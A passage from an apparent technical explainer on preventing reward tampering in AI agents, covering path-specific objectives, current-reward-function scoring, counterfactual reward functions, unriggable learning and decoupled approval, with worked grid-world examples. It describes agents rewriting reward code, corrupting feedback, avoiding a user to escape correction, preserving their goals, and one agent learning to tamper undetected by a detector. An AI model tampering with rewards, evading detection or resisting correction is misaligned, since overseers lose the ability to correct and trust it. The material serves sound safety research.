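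The same criterion also applies when designers cut causal paths by time instead of by variable. In *MONA*, Farquhar and colleagues analyse an agent that chooses each action only for its immediate reward and an approval score for that step. The agent has a control incentive on the state that its action produces next, but not on any later state or reward, whereas an ordinary reinforcement learning agent has a control incentive on all of them. Cutting by time therefore removes the long-run incentive to control any variable, but the agent still has an incentive to harm *Z* if a single action can do so and bring immediate reward.

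### Choosing a baseline

To use the objective, designers need a value for *Z* under the default. Farquhar and colleagues place two conditions on this imputed value.

The value substituted for *Z* must not depend on anything that the action affects. Suppose the designers took the person's position in the ice-cream example from a camera image captured after the agent moved. Pushing the person would change the image and therefore the score, which would restore the path from the action through *Z* to the reward.

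Farquhar and colleagues also require that the imputed value not depend on the policy being trained, so that the usual proofs that training will converge still apply. In the paperclip game, for example, suppose the imputed value does depend on the current policy. If that policy is to shut down, the imputed button is unpressed and training moves the agent towards making paperclips. The imputed button is then pressed, so training moves the agent back towards shutting down. With deterministic policies, training never converges. Some methods break this condition, such as decoupled approval, a method for preventing reward tampering that takes its baseline from the current policy but uses a separate sample of the action.

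Farquhar and colleagues suggest three baselines:

| Baseline | Imputed value of *Z* after *n* steps | When it is suitable |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | A sample of what *Z* would be if the agent followed a trusted default policy | The designers can simulate the whole system |
| State | A sample from a rule for how *Z* changes, given the current state | The designers know how *Z* tends to change naturally |
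| Fixed | The current or initial value of *Z* | The designers can record *Z* and expect it to change little |

They regard the policy baseline as the most principled and the other two as heuristics. One way to prevent reward tampering is to score plans with the current reward function, which uses a fixed baseline. Another is to score them with the reward function that default behaviour would have produced, which uses a policy baseline. Using the agent's actual policy and the real dynamics to fill in *Z* gives back the ordinary objective and its control incentive.

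The policy baseline needs a default that is harmless to *Z*. Carey gives the example of a recommender system that could raise its click rate by changing users' opinions. The default is to show inert posts that leave those opinions unchanged. The system then receives credit for the clicks its real recommendations would get from users who had seen only inert posts. This removes the gain from changing what people want while still rewarding the system for recommending things they already want. The designers have to estimate these hypothetical clicks because they can't observe them directly.

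### The ice-cream example in full

Farquhar and colleagues test the objective on the earlier ice-cream example, in which a person blocks the short path and that person's position is the delicate state. The full rewards are as follows:

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Long path | 1, episode ends | 1, episode ends |
| Short path | Nothing happens | 10, episode ends |
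| Barge | 0, person falls into the river | Nothing happens |

As before, a standard agent barges and then takes the short path. Its return is 10, or −1 after subtracting the barging penalty of 11. Here Farquhar and colleagues use the penalty only to measure the harm, and the agents never train on it.

With a fixed baseline, the path-specific objective scores every plan as if the person stayed on the path. Barging and then taking the short path scores 0, because the person is still treated as blocking it. The long path scores 1, so the agent takes it and gets a return of 1 with or without the barging penalty. That return is much lower than the standard agent's 10, but the reward function did not fully describe what the designers wanted.

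The agent prefers to go straight to the long path only if delay lowers its score. Without discounting, barging first and then taking the long path also scores 0 + 1 = 1, as does wasting a step on the blocked short path, so the agent has no incentive to barge but no reason to avoid it either. A discount factor slightly below 1 makes taking the long path immediately the best choice.

Suppose the agent sometimes acts at random. If it accidentally pushes the person into the river, it updates the fixed baseline to the person's current position. The short path then scores 10, and the agent takes it. Farquhar and colleagues consider this desirable in many cases, because the agent responds to changes in *Z* without deliberately causing them.

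This adaptive behaviour depends on which fixed value the designers use. If they used the person's initial position for the whole episode, the agent would keep scoring the short path as blocked and take the long path even when the person was already in the river.

Farquhar and colleagues report results for an agent that acts at random 10% of the time, but they don't specify how it picks the random action. Suppose it takes its intended action with probability 0.9 and each of the other two with probability 0.05. Once the person is in the river, the agent intends to take the short path, and its expected return is

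$$V_{\text{river}} = 0.9 \times 10 + 0.05 \times 1 + 0.05 \times V_{\text{river}}, \quad\text{so}\quad V_{\text{river}} = \frac{9.05}{0.95} \approx 9.53.$$

While the person is on the path, the agent intends to take the long path:

$$V_{\text{path}} = 0.9 \times 1 + 0.05 \times V_{\text{path}} + 0.05 \times V_{\text{river}}, \quad\text{so}\quad V_{\text{path}} \approx 1.45.$$

The agent accidentally barges in 0.05/0.95, or about 5.3%, of episodes. The penalty of 11 therefore costs 0.58 on average, leaving about 0.87.

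The paper's figures are 1.43 without the penalty and 0.9 with it. The calculation gives 1.43 and 0.88 if the agent always takes the long path after wasting a step on the short one. If the random action is instead drawn uniformly from all three actions, including the intended one, the results are about 1.30 and 0.92.

Under the first rule, an agent that kept to the long path after an accident would get only about 0.45 with the penalty, compared with 0.87 for the adaptive agent. The harm has already happened in both cases, and the adaptive agent at least reaches the ice cream in time.

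Accidents also raise the adaptive agent's ordinary return, from 1 to 1.45. The path-specific objective excludes this gain, so the agent has no incentive to become clumsier. But if developers trained several such agents and kept the one with the highest ordinary return, they would select for clumsiness.

A bad default can undo the benefit of the objective. Suppose the designers used a policy baseline with barging as the default action. The objective would then be calculated as if the person will be in the river at the next step, whatever the agent does now. Without discounting, trying the blocked short path twice would score 10, the same as barging and then taking the short path. The agent could therefore choose to barge, which would push the person into the river. If it tried the blocked path instead, the person would still be there at the next step and the agent would face the same choice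 again. It could keep trying the path indefinitely and earn nothing, while expecting 10 points each time.

Even a reasonable baseline can leave the agent indifferent to harm. Suppose the person normally leaves the path after one time step, and the designers use a state baseline that captures this. The agent plans to wait one time step and then take the short path for 10 points, which is better than taking the long path. However, pushing the person first also scores 10, because the objective is calculated as if the path will be clear either way. The agent therefore has no reason to prefer one plan over the other.

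## Scoring plans with the current reward function

The simplest baseline is a fixed value, in this case the agent's current reward function. The agent scores every plan with that function, even a plan that would replace it. Everitt and colleagues call this method of preventing reward tampering current-RF optimisation, where RF stands for "reward function".

Let $Z_t$ be the reward function in place at time $t$, and let $R(S_t; Z_t)$ be the reward it gives to the state $S_t$. At time $k$, an ordinary agent and a current-RF agent maximise the expected values of these two sums, where $m$ is the last time step:

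$$\text{ordinary: } \sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; Z_t) \qquad\qquad \text{current-RF: } \sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; Z_k).$$

The only difference is the subscript on $Z$. The function $Z_k$ is already in place when the agent acts at time $k$, so the action can't change it.

In the earlier example, a current-RF agent scores both plans with the original code. Honest work is still worth 100, but rewriting the code and then doing nothing is worth 0 instead of 300.

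To score plans with its current reward function, an agent needs a model of its environment. It simulates the states that each possible policy would lead to, applies its current reward function to them and adds up the rewards. According to *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019), this is easiest when the agent knows the parameters of its reward function. An agent that learns only from the rewards it receives can't do the calculation directly, because those rewards come from whatever function is running at the time.

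### The Gödel machine

The idea goes back to a self-rewriting program that Schmidhuber (2003) described in *Gödel Machines*. Everitt and colleagues think Schmidhuber may have been the first to encounter the problem of reward function tampering.

A Gödel machine can rewrite any part of its own code, including its utility function. It searches for possible rewrites and makes one only if it finds a proof that switching would give more utility than carrying on unchanged, as measured by the utility function it has before the switch. A rewrite that computes the same utility function faster might pass this test. Replacing the utility function with one that always returns the maximum would usually fail, because the machine would then have no reason to pursue its old goal.

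The test protects the utility function but not its inputs. By default, a Gödel machine's utility is the sum of the reward signals it expects to receive during the rest of its life. Schmidhuber mentions environments where the machine gets the most reward by repeating one action that activates a pleasure centre. In such an environment, the machine may delete most of its software, including the part that searches for proofs.

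Hibbard proved in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) that an agent will not modify its utility function if it judges changes by its current utility function and makes only those that strictly increase expected utility. Everitt, Filan and colleagues removed the need for a strict increase in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016). Their agent can replace its policy or utility function at every step without penalty. If a new policy would act worse, by the current utility function, after some observation that could occur, adopting it has a strictly lower expected utility than keeping the old one. An optimal agent therefore doesn't adopt it, and the same argument applies at every later step. The agent may still change its policy, but each new policy does as well as the original in every situation that arises.

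The paper illustrates this with an agent that plays chess through a text interface. The agent finds a bug that lets it set its own utility to 1, whatever happens on the board. It uses the bug if it scores the future with the utility function it will have after the change, but not if it scores the future with its current function and predicts that the change would make it play worse chess. As with the Gödel machine, the result doesn't cover the inputs, so the agent might still tamper with the program that reports the state of the board.

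### Two ways to predict later actions

The chess agent avoids the bug only because it predicts how the change would affect its later moves. Current-RF optimisation determines how the agent scores future states, but doesn't by itself require this prediction. The prediction matters because future states also depend on the agent's later actions, which will follow the reward function in place at the time.

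If the function changes, the agent may undo its own work. In the rocks-and-diamonds world, it might push rocks into the goal area for several steps and then, after the user corrects the function, push them out again to make room for diamonds. Everitt and colleagues call this time-inconsistency, or TI, and describe two kinds of agent that handle it differently:

- A *TI-considering* agent predicts that its later actions will follow the reward function in place at the time.
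- A *TI-ignoring* agent plans as if all its later actions will follow the current function. In reality they will follow the later one, as they do for a TI-considering agent.

**The TI-considering diagram.** Because the decisions may serve different reward functions, the diagram treats them as belonging to different agents. With two decisions, agent 1 chooses $A_1$ and receives rewards according to $Z_1$. Agent 2 chooses $A_2$ to maximise reward according to $Z_2$. There is no arrow from $Z_2$ to agent 1's rewards, so agent 1 can't gain by tampering in the usual way. However, $A_2$ depends on $Z_2$, which leaves the path

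$$A_1 \to Z_2 \to A_2 \to S_3 \to R_3.$$

Agent 1 can therefore still have a control incentive on the reward function. It benefits if agent 2 shares its goal, so it has a reason to preserve the current function. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that capable AI systems would generally try to preserve their goals for this reason.

Everitt and colleagues show that preservation is the only use the agent has for this path if the reward function meets three conditions:

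- It is private, as defined earlier, so it affects the world only through the agent's actions.
- It carries no information about how the environment will behave. Otherwise, the agent might change the function to learn something from the user's reaction.
- It scores the state of the task without referring to the reward function in place at the time. A penalty for editing the code would break this condition, and it could also give the agent a reason to stop the user from editing the code.

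"Preserving" the reward function means keeping later behaviour optimal according to the current function. The agent would have no reason to prevent a change that doubled every reward, because the best policy would stay the same.

In the TI-ignoring diagram, a single agent makes both decisions, and both aim at reward according to $Z_1$. No arrow runs from $Z_2$ to $A_2$ or to any reward, so the agent has no control incentive on the later reward function. This result requires the reward function to be private and to score only the state of the task. It holds whether or not the function carries information, because the agent plans as if it will never observe later versions. The diagram still permits control incentives on $S_2$ and $S_3$, which the agent must influence to do its task.

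In the general path-specific formula, TI-considering and TI-ignoring agents both hold $Z$ fixed when they score states, but only the TI-ignoring agent also holds it fixed when it predicts its own actions.

The two agents also plan differently. A TI-ignoring agent simulates each policy from start to finish and picks the one that scores best under the current reward function. A TI-considering agent works backwards from the last step. For every possible state and reward function, it finds the action that scores best under that function. It then uses these predictions to choose the action one step earlier, and so on back to the present.

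Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that some versions of SARSA are naturally TI-considering and that Q-learning is naturally TI-ignoring. SARSA estimates the value of an action using the action that the agent actually takes next, so its estimates reflect how the agent will behave. Q-learning uses the next action with the highest estimated value, whether or not the agent takes it. Everitt and colleagues also warn that a TI-ignoring agent optimises a hypothetical outcome, which may limit how developers can train it.

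### Rocks and diamonds

An appendix to an earlier version of the same paper works through an example in which the user wants diamonds. The agent acts twice. Each time, it can look for a diamond, which succeeds 25% of the time, collect a rock, which always succeeds, or ask an expert or a fool what to collect. It earns 1 point whenever it collects something that matches the latest answer. The expert has already told the agent, correctly, to collect diamonds, and the fool always says "rock".

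An ordinary agent compares these plans:

- Looking for a diamond twice is worth 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5.
- Asking the fool and then collecting a rock is worth 0 + 1 = 1.

It therefore asks the fool. A TI-ignoring agent scores the rock by the expert's answer, so the second plan is worth 0 and the agent looks for diamonds. A TI-considering agent also looks for diamonds, because it predicts that asking the fool would lead it to collect a rock, which is worth 0 under its current reward function.

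The two versions behave differently when the initial reward function is wrong. In the grid world, each rock in the goal area is initially worth +1 and each diamond −1, while the user wants the reverse. The paper's layout has two rocks and one diamond. The table shows the reward per step under three reward functions, once the agent has finished moving the objects.

| What the agent does first | What it then collects | Function in place by then | Initial function | Intended function |
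|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids the user and both number tiles | Two rocks | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Crosses the user's tile | One diamond | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Changes the diamond number to +1 | Two rocks and one diamond | 3 | 1 | −1 |

**The ordinary agent** tampers, as described earlier, because the last option pays it 3 points per step.

**The TI-considering agent** uses the initial reward function. It leaves the number tiles alone, but it also avoids the user and collects the rocks. Under the initial function, being corrected would give −1 point per step, so even standing still for the rest of the episode, at 0 per step, would be better. The outcome for the user is −2 per step, which is worse than the −1 from the ordinary agent's tampering.

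**The TI-ignoring agent** plans as if it will collect two rocks whatever happens to the reward function. It therefore expects 2 points per step from all three options and prefers the quickest. In the paper's layout, a wall blocks one side of the starting tile, and the shortest route to the rocks crosses the user's tile. The agent takes this route, and the user corrects the reward function. The agent then plans with the corrected function and collects the diamond, as intended.

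This good result depends partly on where the user stands. If the user's tile were off the shortest route, the TI-ignoring agent would have no reason to go there and would collect the rocks. The user would have to go to the agent to correct it, but the agent would have no incentive to evade the user.

### Preserving the function or ignoring changes

Everitt, Filan and colleagues favoured agents that predict the effects of changes to themselves and so preserve their goals. They measured performance by the initial utility function because they assumed it captures what the designers want. By that measure, an agent that ignores such changes can do arbitrarily badly, because it is indifferent to replacing its policy with a useless one. In the grid world, the initial function is wrong, so the agent that preserves it does worse. In the later paper, Everitt and colleagues say the choice depends on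 whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it.

Preserving the reward function can mean resisting correction, as in the grid world, and it can also interfere with learning. If the designers intend the reward function to improve as the agent gathers evidence about what people want, a TI-considering agent has a reason to modify itself so that it no longer learns. Everitt, Filan and colleagues point out a similar problem with exploration. Designers often make an agent try actions that seem worse than the best known option, so that it can discover better ones. This usually lowers the agent's expected score, so the agent may remove the exploration.

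A TI-ignoring agent does not resist correction, but it makes no effort to protect the reward function from damage. Suppose the reward function in the grid world is correct from the start, and the tile that controls the diamond's value lies on the shortest route to the diamond. The agent walks over the tile and changes the value to −1. It then has no reason to put anything in the goal area, so the user gets 0 per step instead of 1. A TI-considering agent would go around the tile. How much this matters in practice depends on how stable the reward function is, that is, how often ordinary work damages it.

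A TI-ignoring agent also fails to plan for corrections it could foresee. Everitt and colleagues imagine a process that makes diamonds and can't be stopped once it starts. After a million diamonds, any more would harm the user, who would then try to change the reward function. The agent starts the process anyway because its current function rewards diamonds. It wouldn't prevent the user from changing the function later, but the change wouldn't stop the process.

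Everitt and colleagues call an agent weakly corrigible if it has no incentive to prevent the user from updating its objective. A strongly corrigible agent would also help keep such updates possible, for example by repairing a broken communication channel. It would avoid changes that are hard to reverse and that the user might later object to. An agent that ignores time-inconsistency is only weakly corrigible.

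These problems arise even though the agent adopts each new reward function. If the designers instead keep the initial function permanently, the agent can't benefit from corrections. In the grid world, it would keep collecting rocks after the user told it to stop.

### Frozen models of user preferences

Designers can apply the same method to a system that could influence its users, by scoring its actions with a fixed model of what the users want. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) also uses the example of a recommender system that could get more clicks by changing users' opinions. If the designers model a user's opinions at the start and score each post by the clicks this model predicts, later changes in the user's opinions have no direct effect on the score.

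An indirect effect may remain because opinions, unlike reward code that is kept private, also affect what the user does. Someone with new opinions may search for different things or talk to different people, and this could change which posts the system can recommend. To remove the incentive completely, the designers would also have to predict the user's later behaviour as if their opinions had stayed the same.

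Developers often train a reward model on people's preferences and then train an AI system to maximise the reward that model gives. According to *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, this can amount to using a frozen preference model. The paper compares this with scoring each action by the user's preferences at the time. In its example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a user called Bob or do nothing. Bob initially rates seeing them at −100, but seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates seeing more at +100. If the system uses Bob's current preferences at each step, it loses 100 points the first time it shows them and gains 100 each time after that, so it converts him whenever there are more than two steps. If it uses his initial preferences throughout, it never shows them.

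But suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the developers build the model. The frozen model then gives +100 each time the system shows him a conspiracy theory, so the system keeps showing them and Bob remains a conspiracy theorist. If it stopped, he would return to his earlier views. The paper calls this "reward lock-in". The system has no control incentive on Bob's preferences, since its score would be the same if they changed. They persist as a side effect of the system showing him what the model rates highly.

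A therapy chatbot could cause the same problem. If its reward model is based on a client who currently approves of their own unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot may encourage those patterns. The client might have come to question them later, but the model would still reward the chatbot for encouraging them.

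## Scoring plans with the reward function that default behaviour would have produced

A frozen reward function keeps any mistakes it had when the designers froze it. Designers can instead let people continue correcting the function, but score the agent with the version those people would have produced if the agent had followed a harmless default policy. This is a policy baseline, and Everitt and colleagues call the resulting function a counterfactual reward function.

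### Counterfactual reward functions

Let $S_t$ be the state that the agent's real actions lead to, and let $\tilde Z_t$ be the reward function that would have been in place at time $t$ under the default policy. At time $k$, the agent maximises the expected value of

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \tilde Z_t).$$

For example, suppose the initial function wrongly gives +1 per step for a rock in the goal area and −1 for a diamond. Under the default policy, the agent waits near the user, who corrects both numbers after three of the ten steps. The agent can put one object in the goal area at the start and can't move it afterwards. It can also evade the user, which leaves the real function unchanged. The table shows each plan's total score under three scoring methods.

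| Plan | Function actually in place | Initial function | Counterfactual function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock, accept correction | 3 − 7 = −4 | 10 | −4 |
| Rock, evade the user | 10 | 10 | −4 |
| Diamond, accept correction | −3 + 7 = 4 | −10 | 4 |
| Diamond, evade the user | −10 | −10 | 4 |

An ordinary agent places the rock and evades the user. An agent that plans with the initial function also places the rock, because it doesn't account for the coming correction. The counterfactual agent places the diamond and gains nothing by evading the user.

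Everitt and colleagues draw this as a "twin network", a diagram with two copies of the world. The agent chooses the actions in one copy and the default policy chooses them in the other. Both copies start from the same state and have a user with the same real preferences. The reward takes the state from the agent's copy and the reward function from the default copy:

$$A_1 \to S_2 \to R_2 \leftarrow \tilde Z_2 \leftarrow \tilde A_1.$$

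No arrow leads from the agent's action $A_1$ to the counterfactual reward function $\tilde Z_2$. The action can still change the real reward function $Z_2$, but that change affects the agent's reward only through its own later choices, along the path $A_1 \to Z_2 \to A_2 \to S_3 \to R_3$. This path exists because the real function is evidence about what the user would have done under the default policy. If the reward function meets the three conditions given earlier for TI-considering agents, the real function is useful to the agent only for learning about the counterfactual one. Designers usually want this, although Everitt and colleagues warn that an agent might forcefully interrogate its user to get the information.

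To score a policy, the agent predicts the states and corrections the policy would lead to and infers from them what the user wants. It then simulates how a user with those preferences would have corrected the reward function under the default policy, and applies the resulting functions to the predicted states. In the grid world, an agent following the default policy goes to the user's tile and stays there. An agent that has learned how the user makes corrections can predict that the user would then change the function to reward diamonds, so it collects the diamond. Unlike a TI-ignoring agent, it doesn't need the user to be on its route.

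A drawback of this method is that the agent may ignore a real correction that the user would not have made under the default policy. In the earlier example of the diamond-making process that can't be stopped, suppose the default policy never starts the process. Under that policy, the user never sees a million diamonds and never changes the reward function, so the counterfactual function keeps rewarding diamonds. The agent therefore starts the process and carries on when the user objects.

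Everitt and colleagues suggest a partial remedy in which the agent is TI-ignoring towards changes in the learning process itself. If counterfactual scoring causes trouble, the user can then replace the learning process with one that always returns the current reward function.

In an alternative called direct learning, the agent treats the user's real preferences as an unknown fact and infers them from feedback. In the grid world, this agent visits a trustworthy user as soon as possible. However, the designers have to specify how feedback depends on preferences, and the agent can't check this specification because it never observes the preferences. A common assumption is that users act more or less rationally, but this may not hold for feedback that the agent has corrupted. A counterfactual agent can instead learn from experience how corrections come about, if the process works the same way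 under the default policy.

### Unriggable and uninfluenceable learning

An agent that learns its reward function while it acts may be able to steer what it learns. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, distinguish two conditions that limit this. Their main example is a child who decides between banking and medicine by asking one parent and accepting the answer. The child can earn 10 points if the answer is "banker" but only 1 point if it is "doctor". How much control the child has depends on what the parents would say:

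- If the parents always agree, asking either one reveals a fact that the child can't change. The learning process is *uninfluenceable*.
- If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the child can't make "banker" more likely by choosing whom to ask. The process is *unriggable*. But when the parents disagree, the choice of parent still determines the career.
- If the child knows that the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can pick a career by picking a parent. The process is *riggable*.

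For the formal definitions, let $h$ be a complete history of the agent's actions and observations, $\mu$ an environment, and $\xi$ the agent's prior beliefs about which environment it is in. A learning process $\rho$ gives the probability $P(R \mid h, \rho)$ of each reward function $R$ after each history. It is uninfluenceable if there is some rule $\eta$, linking environments to reward functions, such that

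$$P(R \mid h, \rho) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h, \xi).$$

The environment then determines the reward function, or at least the probability of each possible one, and the history only provides evidence about the environment. The agent can still affect how much it learns, but it can't change what the environment has determined.

To define unriggability, let $e_\rho(h) = \sum_R P(R \mid h, \rho)\,R$ be the average reward function after history $h$. The process is unriggable if, from any partial history $h_m$,

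$$\sum_{h} P(h \mid h_m, \pi, \xi)\, e_\rho(h)$$

is the same for every policy $\pi$. With independent parents, asking the mother and asking the father both give an average of half the banker function plus half the doctor function. But no rule $\eta$ can describe this process. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the rule would have to make "banker" certain to match the mother's answer and "doctor" certain to match the father's.

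Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an agent can still manipulate some unriggable ones. Suppose a human will tell a household robot either to tidy or to cook, with equal probability, after four of the day's ten steps. The robot earns 1 point for each step it spends on the right job, so it expects half a point per step while guessing. If it waits for the instruction, it expects 4 × 0.5 + 6 = 8 points. If it can instead fix its own reward function by tossing a fair coin at the start, it expects 10. Each job is still equally likely, so the process is unriggable, but the robot now ignores what the human wants.

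Scoring the robot by what the human would have chosen if the robot had waited removes this advantage. The coin would match the human's choice only half the time, so following the coin all day would be worth 5 points.

Armstrong and colleagues give an example in which the agent reverses its goal. A coin toss decides whether the agent plays white or black at chess, and it normally gets a reward if its side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the reward functions for the two sides without changing which side it will play. It is still equally likely to end up with either function, so the process is unriggable. But after the swap it gets the reward for losing, which is much easier. If it would win half its games by trying to win and can always lose on purpose, swapping raises its expected reward from 0.5 to 1.

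*Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (Armstrong, 2020) shows how this framework corresponds to the one Everitt and colleagues use. In a comment on the post, Carey guessed at a causal reading of the two conditions, in which unriggability would mean that the agent's decision has zero average effect on the reward function, and uninfluenceability would mean that it has zero effect in each individual case.

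Whether the human was going to say "tidy" or "cook", the robot's coin gives it the wrong job half the time. These changes cancel out on average, but each one matters to the human concerned. Path-specific objectives are meant to meet the stricter condition by using the default value of *Z* separately for each random draw.

Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. If the set of possible environments is large enough, then for any unriggable process one can construct an uninfluenceable process with the same average reward function after every history. An agent would behave the same way under both. For the child with independent parents, the construction uses 1.5 times the banker function minus 0.5 times the doctor function when both parents would say "banker". Neither parent would recognise this as their advice, so the equivalence doesn't make the original process safe.

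A riggable process can even lead an agent to choose an action that is worse under all its possible reward functions. Suppose asking the mother loses the child 1 point, whichever career is right, and the child knows that she would say "banker" while the father would say "doctor". The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 point available after asking the father. Yet asking the father would have been better by either reward function. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an optimal agent with an unriggable process never accepts a certain loss under all its possible reward functions. For any riggable process, some relabelling of the reward functions produces such a loss.

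They tested these ideas in a small grid world, training each agent 1,000 times with Q-learning. The agent starts one square from the father and two from the mother, with money on one side of it and a stethoscope on the other. The money is worth 10 under the banker function, the stethoscope is worth 1 under the doctor function, and each step costs 0.1. An agent that asks neither parent uses an equal mixture of the two functions. The counterfactual agent has a default policy of walking to the mother, so the correct reward function is whichever one she would name. The table gives each agent's expected reward under that function.

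| What the parents would say | Standard agent | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money: 9.5 | Takes the money: 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking: −0.1 | Takes the stethoscope: 0.9 |
| Either answer, independently | Asks the father and obeys: 2.45 | Asks the mother and obeys: 5.0 |
| Same answer, not known in advance | Asks the father and obeys: 5.2 | Asks the father and obeys: 5.2 |

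In the first case, the standard agent already knows what the mother will say, but it has to visit her before her answer counts. In the second, it avoids both parents because an answer would replace its mixed reward function with the doctor function. It scores itself 4.9, although it achieves nothing either parent would want. In the third, it asks the father because he is closer, and it expects to score 5.2, but the real figure is 2.45 because he disagrees with the mother half the time.

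The experiment defines the mother's answer as correct, so it can't show whether her advice is good. It does show that counterfactual scoring removes the agent's reasons to ask pointless questions, avoid useful ones or choose whom to ask by convenience.

Armstrong and colleagues show that the same construction works for any learning process. They compare it to telling an agent to maximise the reward function that someone would have written down and put in an envelope if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can put its own message in the envelope, but it would learn nothing about what the original message would have been by doing so. They warn, however, that a learning process humans can modify while it is running will almost certainly be riggable. Designers who want an uninfluenceable process must therefore settle a great deal in advance.

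### Decoupled approval

Counterfactual scoring requires a prediction of what people would have done. Decoupled approval, which Uesato and colleagues developed, instead uses feedback that people actually give. A supervisor rates how good an action would be, taking its long-term consequences into account. The agent then needs to maximise only the immediate rating. At each step, the policy-gradient version of the algorithm does the following:

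1. It draws an action *a* from the current policy and, independently, a query *k* from the same policy.
2. The agent carries out *a*, which may corrupt the feedback channel.
3. The supervisor rates *k*, and the agent receives the possibly corrupted rating $\tilde d$.
4. The algorithm changes the policy parameters $\theta$ by $\alpha\,\tilde d\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)$, where $\alpha$ is the step size and $s$ is the current state. A higher rating gives *k* a larger push towards being chosen again.

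If *k* were always the same as *a*, this would be ordinary learning from approval.

In the simplest example, the agent can work, which deserves a rating of 1, or tamper, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to the rating given. Under ordinary approval, working receives 1 and tampering receives 10, so the agent learns to tamper. Under decoupled approval, suppose the policy chooses each action half the time. Half of all ratings then have 10 added, whichever action the query was about. Queries about working receive 1 + 5 = 6 on average, and queries about tampering receive 0 + 5 = 5. If the policy tampers with probability *p*, the averages are 1 + 10*p* and 10*p*, so working still receives 1 more on average.

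The proof assumes that corruption adds the same amount to the rating whatever the query is. This amount is independent of *k*, so it contributes its mean times the mean of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)$ to the average update. The second mean is zero because the action probabilities always add up to 1, so corruption doesn't change the average update.

Uesato and colleagues tested this in the simulated world where two movable blocks store the agent's feedback. Small apples are worth 1 each, and a large apple worth 10 lies behind a door that the agent can unlock by standing on a sensor. Collecting the large apple ends the episode. A neural network trained on the true rewards plays the supervisor, and it does nothing to recognise or punish tampering. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the received feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

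| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Mean true return |
|---|---|---|
| Trained directly on the true rewards | 6% | 14.8 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |

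The agent in the first row gains nothing by moving the blocks, so its 6% tampering rate measures accidents. Decoupled approval with policy gradients has the same rate. Each figure is an average over two training runs, measured over 5,000 episodes. Tampering rates varied by less than 3 percentage points between runs for all agents except the ordinary ones, so the fall from 18% to 6% is probably real. Returns varied by up to 1 point, so the difference between 13.4 and 13.7 may be noise.

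Much of the improvement over ordinary reinforcement learning came from having agents maximise only immediate approval, before decoupling was added. Such agents have no reason to look for the blocks, and the non-decoupled ones tampered only when they came across a block while collecting apples. Decoupling removed the incentive to tamper in those cases too.

The tampering detector detected every episode with tampering when the researchers tested it on an ordinary agent that was not in its training data. But an agent trained against the detector learned to spin between the two blocks and move each one a little at a time, and it tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

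In a second task, the supervisor had learned to give low ratings to tampering. Ordinary reinforcement learning agents tampered in 68% of episodes, but all the approval agents did so in between 1% and 3%, with or without decoupling. Decoupling may therefore be unnecessary when the supervisor recognises tampering, although tampering may also have been harder to discover in this task.

Uesato and colleagues consider their assumption about corruption too strong for many real settings. It fails for what they call self-aggrandizing actions, which raise the rating of queries about those same actions. For example, an assistant might persuade its supervisor that persuasion is good. The method also needs accurate ratings, and people may find it hard to rate an action that the agent hasn't carried out.

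### A baseline that changes during training

Decoupled approval takes its baseline from the current policy, which seems to go against Farquhar and colleagues' advice on convergence. The imputed value does meet their other condition, because *k* has no effect on the corruption caused by *a*. But as training changes the policy, it also changes how often the feedback is corrupted.

This dependence does no harm in the example above, because the corruption raises both ratings equally and cancels out when the algorithm compares them. In the Q-learning version, the learned values can still be wrong, but Uesato and colleagues prove that the difference between the values of any two actions converges to the true difference in approval.

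With other kinds of corruption, the effect may not cancel out. Suppose tampering reverses the sign of every rating instead of adding 10. If the policy tampers with probability *p*, queries about working receive 1 − 2*p* on average, while queries about tampering still receive 0. Working scores higher only when *p* is below one half. Above that, each update makes the agent tamper more. With a fixed default policy that never tampers, working would always score higher by 1.

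The changing baseline can cause problems even when the corruption only adds a constant. Suppose the policy tampers 90% of the time during half of training and 10% of the time during the other half. Queries about tampering are most common in the half when the agent tampers most. Over all of training, they receive an average reward of 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 1 = 8.2, while queries about working receive 1 + 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1 = 2.8. The changing policy influences both the queries and the corruption, so they are correlated even though neither affects the other.

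The Q-learning version corrects for this by weighting each update in inverse proportion to its query's probability. In the example, the averages become 6 for working and 5 for tampering. Uesato and colleagues ran each version 100 times on the simple work-or-tamper problem. With the correction, the learned values favoured working more than 80% of the time in 98 runs. This happened in 15 runs without the correction and in none without decoupling. In the apple task, leaving out the correction raised the tampering rate from 12% to 19%.

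So decoupled approval can converge with a moving baseline, but only because of its assumption about corruption and, for Q-learning, the extra correction. Choosing actions with a fixed default policy during training would avoid the moving baseline, but the agent would then receive feedback only in situations that policy leads to. Uesato and colleagues use the current policy partly because it concentrates feedback on the situations the agent is likely to meet.

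### Which default to choose

A default of doing nothing can leave people without the chance to teach the agent anything, even though it may seem the safest choice. In the grid world, an agent that stands still never reaches the user's tile, so the user never corrects the reward function. Under this default, the counterfactual reward function would reward rocks for the whole episode. The agent would push both rocks into the goal area, for a real outcome of −2 per step, and would keep them there even if it crossed the user's tile and received the correction.

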